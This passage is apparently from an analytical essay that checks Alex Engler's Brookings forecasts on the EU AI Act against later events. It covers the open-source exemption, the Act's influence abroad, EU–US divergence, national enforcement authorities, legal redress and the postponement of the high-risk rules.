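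The Act is less clear about what the firm may ask of the group. Article 53(2) frees the group from giving information to companies that build on its model. But Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", so, read literally, it would require the group to sign an agreement with a firm it has never dealt with, about information that Article 53(2) allows it to withhold. The text does not settle this conflict, though a court or the Commission may well read the two articles together in the group's favour.

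### Engler's influence on the exemption

The law places much lighter demands on open-source models than the French draft did, as Engler had publicly urged. But he wanted no duties on release, and the law gives open-source developers at least two. It adopts his other proposals on GPAI only in part. It provides for a code of practice that developers may choose to sign, but the code is a way of meeting binding duties, whereas Engler and Renda had suggested a voluntary code instead of such duties. The law does not discourage API access for high-risk uses or require anyone to hand over a model.

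The idea behind the legal affairs committee's recital on open source was probably in circulation by March 2022, five months before Engler's essay of 24 August and two months before the French draft. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) dates from 2 March, and the amendments that other members tabled later that month, published by the European Parliament (2022), do not include the recital. It must have come either from Axel Voss's draft or from a later compromise between the political groups, and compromises usually combine proposals that members have already tabled. The final wording could be later, since the committee approved the opinion on 5 September, by 17 votes to one, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). However, other preparations for the autumn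 session took up much of the time between the essay and the vote.

The wording provides little further evidence of a connection. Engler and the committee both wanted to exempt open-source AI "until" a certain event, but they chose different events and gave different reasons. The committee wrote that open-source licences already place liability on the user, and that open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP. Engler wrote about the power of large technology companies and what the public can learn from open models. The adopted Act has yet another reason, that published models need less documentation. The Act's structure, with light duties for most models and heavier ones above a threshold, is closer to the joint paper of 2023 than to anything Engler wrote, but others were also proposing tiers by then.

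The campaigners knew Engler's work and cited it. Open Future reported on the essay the day it came out, and Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) quoted his proposed exemption at length. The joint paper links to the essay in its introduction, where EleutherAI and the others set out the benefits of openness, but not in its recommendations. Engler therefore probably supplied some of the arguments that campaigners took to legislators, but the citations don't show that those arguments changed a vote or a clause.

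Others with more influence were pressing for the same result. In October 2022, GitHub, the largest platform for sharing software, released a position paper, *EU AI Act*, which reminded legislators that GitHub had more than 22 million developers in Europe. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* argued, much as Engler had, that open systems are a check on large companies that keep their models secret. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured codes of conduct. Mistral, a French company that published its models, lobbied against the rules.

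On the other side, researchers led by the AI Now Institute, a policy institute in New York, argued against exempting general-purpose models of any kind. Their April 2023 brief, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, had more than 50 supporters. One of its lead authors was Timnit Gebru, and Engler had used her conflict with Google as an argument for open models. They said that choices about data and design create risks that companies further down the chain cannot remove, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. Supporters of the French draft had made a similar case in 2022. According to ITIF's *Should the EU Regulate General Purpose AI Systems?* (2022), they believed that only duties on the underlying models could keep the risks of later high-risk applications low.

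The final law imposed binding duties on GPAI developers in general, as the opponents wanted, but relieved open-source developers of some of them. Pressure from both sides would be expected to produce such a compromise with or without Engler's essay, and no negotiator is known to have credited him with the exemption. The governments that resisted the Parliament's rules in 2023 had votes in the Council and a national company to protect, which explains the final concession more simply than an essay from the previous summer does.

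## Engler's forecasts on the Act's reach abroad and its enforcement

Engler's other Brookings papers on the Act dealt mainly with questions that affect both open and closed systems, such as the Act's influence abroad and whether the EU could enforce it. It is too early to judge many of his predictions because they concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for these.

### The Brussels effect

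In June 2022, Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Act would set a world standard only in part, and that the result would depend on whether companies could cheaply treat Europe separately. Some EU policymakers wanted to pass the Act quickly so that it would set a world standard as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had done. The GDPR is the usual example of this "Brussels effect". Many websites adopted its consent requirements for all visitors because one process was simpler than several (the de facto effect). Multinational companies then opposed foreign laws that conflicted with their new practices, which helped persuade other countries to pass similar laws (the de jure effect).

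Engler expected the Act to have a strong effect abroad on AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices and vehicles. Foreign manufacturers must meet EU rules to sell these products in Europe, and they save money by making one version for every market. But the Act leaves the technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments try to influence the standards. He concluded that the EU could require rules for AI in products but would not write them alone.

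For AI that makes decisions about people, Engler distinguished between international platforms and local software. LinkedIn's systems for placing job advertisements and suggesting candidates use data from a single worldwide network, so the company can't easily run them differently in Europe. He expected LinkedIn and its owner Microsoft, a donor to Brookings, to resist laws outside the EU that conflicted with the Act. A firm that makes software for screening CVs may build a separate model for each job or language, so it can apply the Act's rules to just its European models. Engler thought such a firm might keep logs everywhere, because that costs little once the code exists, but outside Europe would often skip expensive steps like human oversight.

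His third forecast was that websites around the world would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a line of text is easy. He was less sure that phone apps would do the same, because companies often adapt them to each country. He considered these disclosures a visible but minor change.

Two months later, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected the Act to have more influence than Engler did. They also compared the cost of making two versions of a product with the cost of selling the European version everywhere. But they thought other governments were likely to copy parts of the Act because they admired it, because the EU promoted it, or because their own companies already complied. Engler had set aside the influence of EU rules as an example and considered only market pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung were more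 cautious than Engler about chatbot notices.

| Use of AI | Engler, June 2022 | Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022 | EU rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated products | Strong effect, but others help write the rules | Likely, for instance for medical devices | August 2028 |
| International platforms | Strong effect | Likely for high-risk systems of large US technology companies | December 2027 |
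| Local software for decisions about people | Weak effect | Less likely in regional markets such as credit scoring | December 2027 |
| Chatbot notices | Nearly universal on websites | "Modest chance" of similar notices outside the EU | August 2026 |

The first three forecasts are not yet testable. The fourth is testable in principle, but the rule is only four months old. Some American states also have their own laws on chatbots, so if notices become universal, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the EU.

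In the early work on the product rules, employees of large American technology companies have taken part in the European committee that drafts the AI standards, as Engler expected. But the European bodies wrote the first standard to appear, on quality management, specially for the Act, although an international standard for managing AI had existed since 2023.

### Foreign laws and companies since 2022

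Few governments have copied the Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, an American think tank, found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024, but industry had already weakened some of its high-risk provisions. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere because Norway belongs to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area.

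South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's Act more in language than in substance. Both use the terms risk and transparency, but the Korean law does not require developers to get an outside audit before release. As CEPA notes, its maximum fine is about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

This record supports Engler's forecast of a limited de jure effect, and so far it counts against Siegmann and Anderljung's. That could change, since governments may be waiting to see how the high-risk rules work. Bologa thinks a serious accident could also make politicians look for a ready-made law.

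There are more signs of influence on companies. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But an American company that sells AI in Europe has good reason to mention the Act because it has to comply there. Showing a Brussels effect would require evidence that the company also follows the Act for its customers at home.

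### The effect on general-purpose AI

Engler's 2022 report does not discuss GPAI models, although the French draft had proposed rules for them a month earlier. His reasoning suggests that the Act's effect abroad should be strong for these models, because a developer spends a great deal on training one model for the whole world and cannot easily test or document it for Europe alone. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might have a de facto effect abroad on foundation models, partly because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

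Some of this has probably happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for GPAI models in 2025, agreeing to test models that they also sell elsewhere. But at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the code existed, they had already promised to assess severe risks. The EU turned much of what these companies had already promised into binding requirements. Companies can also avoid Europe. Meta, which later refused to sign the code, withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from European developers in 2024, citing uncertainty about EU regulation.

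California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, duties similar to the EU's for systemic-risk models. However, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, so at least that part of the law has an American source.

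### The EU and US compared in April 2023

In Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, Engler found that the two governments agreed on principles. The AI Act, a White House document called the AI Bill of Rights, and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency all include accuracy, safety, security, fairness, transparency and privacy as principles for AI, and all apply them according to the level of risk. But the Act would make these principles binding for many uses, while US agencies mostly had to stretch laws written for other purposes.

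The difference was clear when Engler compared eight kinds of application:

| Application | EU rules, adopted or planned in 2023 | US federal policy in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on jobs, education and credit | High-risk duties, and human involvement under the GDPR | A patchwork of agency actions |
| Consumer products | High-risk duties within existing product checks | Agencies adapting their own rules |
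| Chatbots | Disclosure | None |
| Social media feeds and moderation | Transparency and access for researchers | None |
| Online shopping | Limits on large platforms favouring their own products | None |
| Foundation models | Quality and risk-management duties under discussion | None |
| Facial recognition | Restrictions, and fines under privacy law | Public tests of accuracy and fairness |
| Targeted advertising | Bans on some kinds of targeting, and required explanations | Individual lawsuits |

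Engler was most worried about decisions on jobs, education and credit, and about online platforms. He was more hopeful about physical products, because American exporters already met EU safety rules. He thought it "very likely" that the US and other trading partners would try to influence the EU's standards and eventually adopt them. That forecast can't be tested until the product rules apply in 2028.

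Engler advised the US government to make its agencies finish the AI plans that a 2019 executive order required. A Stanford report had found that only five of 41 major agencies had produced one, and he considered only the health department's plan thorough. He wanted Congress to regulate online platforms and the EU to let regulators adapt the high-risk rules to each sector. He also warned the EU against a general accuracy standard for GPAI models, arguing that it would make little sense for systems with so many uses. The adopted Act contains no such standard.

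He also wanted the EU to make its technical standards free to read. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give two non-profits access to several product standards. Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, argue that a general duty of free access could weaken the incentives of the private bodies that write standards.

### Transatlantic cooperation since 2023

Engler based much of his hope for closer cooperation on the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials that first met in 2021. It had produced a joint study of AI's effect on work, a plan to test privacy-protecting technologies, and a roadmap for common definitions and ways of measuring trustworthy AI. Engler called this an early success, though he noted that the roadmap committed the two sides to little beyond first steps.

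The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Belgium in April 2024 but did not meet in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that in October 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation but promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. This is closer to the collaborative approach Engler recommended in 2022, but without the United States, the partner he considered most important.

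US federal policy moved towards the EU's under Biden and away from it under Trump. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave agencies many new tasks on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That month, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI guidance from its website. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, the kind a biased hiring algorithm would usually cause.

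Some states have moved closer to the EU's approach. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that places duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and lending, but it postponed the law in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a user might otherwise take them for human. Engler had warned that state laws could lead to a fight over whether federal law should override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

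Engler's main forecast, that the US and EU would diverge further, has proved correct, though the reason has changed. In 2023, he described a US federal government that shared the EU's aims but lacked the legal powers to pursue them. Since 2025, the federal government has largely rejected those aims.

### National authorities

In *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, published by Brookings in June 2023 as the trilogue approached, Engler urged legislators to deal with enforcement first. The Parliament wanted a single main authority in each country, with exceptions for areas such as finance and law enforcement. The Commission and the Council would have let each country divide the work among as many authorities as it liked.

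Engler saw advantages in both a single AI authority and enforcement divided among sector regulators, and did not choose between them. A single authority could hire specialists more easily and would make it simpler for countries to coordinate. But one regulator would then oversee hiring algorithms while another oversaw human recruiters, and the AI experts would work apart from the people who understood employment.

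The adopted Act follows the approach of the Commission and the Council. *The AI Act* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that each country needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority serves as the country's single point of contact. Ireland has divided the work among several existing regulators, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. The Commission alone enforces the rules for GPAI models.

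Germany combined the two models. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy, became the country's contact point and complaints office for the Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, it supervises every system not covered by a more specific authority. The financial regulator supervises AI in finance, and existing product regulators remain responsible for their products. In the draft that Monsees and Fuß analysed, the 16 federal states also supervised the AI used by their own public bodies, because several states considered federal oversight unconstitutional. The draft set up a centre within the Bundesnetzagentur to coordinate the authorities, and Monsees and Fuß wanted it to have a clearer mandate to publish common guidance. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the industry association Bitkom welcomed the law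 but warned of a patchwork if the states do not work together.

Germany therefore has both the mix of expertise Engler wanted and the coordination problem he expected from having many authorities. Its regulators have only just begun work, so it is too early to tell whether they will interpret the Act consistently.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The German law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. A week later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed a supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints.

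### Independent assessment

Engler doubted that the Act would create much of a market for independent assessment. Most providers could assess their own high-risk systems, which would be faster and could not end in rejection. Yet ten of the 85 articles in the Commission's proposal dealt with the independent assessors, called notified bodies, and the authorities that approve them. Since he thought independent review was "never strictly required", he asked whether this part of the law was worth the effort.

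Engler was wrong to say "never" about outside assessment. The Commission's proposal let providers of remote biometric identification systems assess themselves only if they fully applied official standards or, where no standards existed, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they had to use a notified body. The adopted Act keeps this rule, which will matter more if the standards remain unfinished. Many medical devices also need outside assessment under existing product law. His broader prediction that independent review will be rare is plausible but can't be tested yet. He also hinted that legislators should simplify the rules on notified bodies, but they did not, and those rules take up 12 of the adopted Act's 113 articles.

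Engler preferred to strengthen public authorities, and he supported the Parliament's proposals to let them examine trained models and carry out unannounced inspections. The adopted Act gives them access to a provider's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. They can also carry out unannounced inspections under the EU's general law on product checks.

### Complaints and lawsuits

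The Commission's 2021 proposal gave individuals no way to complain. The Council later added a right to complain to an authority, and the Parliament added a right to an explanation and a right to go to court if the authority did not resolve the complaint. Engler thought explanations might lead companies to use simpler models, as had happened in American consumer lending. But he warned against relying on individuals to enforce the law, because people often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, specialised lawyers are expensive, and non-profits can take on only a few cases.

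The final Act includes the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but not the right the Parliament had proposed to go to court over an unresolved complaint. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued by letting judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have made it easier for a person who proved that a company had broken the AI Act's rules to show that the violation had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

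A separate law on defective products will cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. Engler's scepticism about individual redress was justified, and people have fewer ways to obtain it than he thought possible in 2023.

### Expertise and the high-risk delay

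Engler's broadest warning was that the Act would fail, and even do harm, if public authorities did not understand AI. He admitted there was little evidence on how well prepared they were, but pointed out that German ministries were struggling to hire data scientists and that Germany's leading graduate programme in data science for public policy took just 20 students a year. Of the five most populous member states, he thought only Spain was well prepared.

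There are still signs of a shortage of expertise. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The late national appointments are weaker evidence, because some delays had political causes. Monsees and Fuß partly blame Germany's change of government, since a new parliament has to start again on any bill that the old one did not pass. The warning about expertise looks right for now, but it won't be clear how much harm the shortage will do until the authorities have handled difficult cases.

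A lack of technical standards caused more immediate trouble. Without them, companies have to work out for themselves what the Act's general requirements mean for their systems. Engler wrote in April 2023 that producing the standards would be a very significant challenge. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still unfinished.

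In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules. Euronews (2025) reported that the affected systems included those that analyse CVs, mark school exams and assess loan applications. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 and the law delaying the rules took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

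The delay supports Engler's 2022 advice that the EU work at the pace that suited Europe rather than hurry to set a world standard. Legislators had set dates that depended on standards nobody had written and authorities many countries had not appointed.

The same law gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Under the Commission's proposal, the office would supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, and systems whose provider also made the underlying GPAI model. LinkedIn is officially a very large online platform, so the office would supervise its hiring systems in place of 27 national regulators. This would concentrate expertise, as Engler thought a single authority could, but at EU level. It would also separate supervision of LinkedIn's algorithms from supervision of human recruiters, which was his main objection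 to a single authority.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes only give the EU more time without fixing this.
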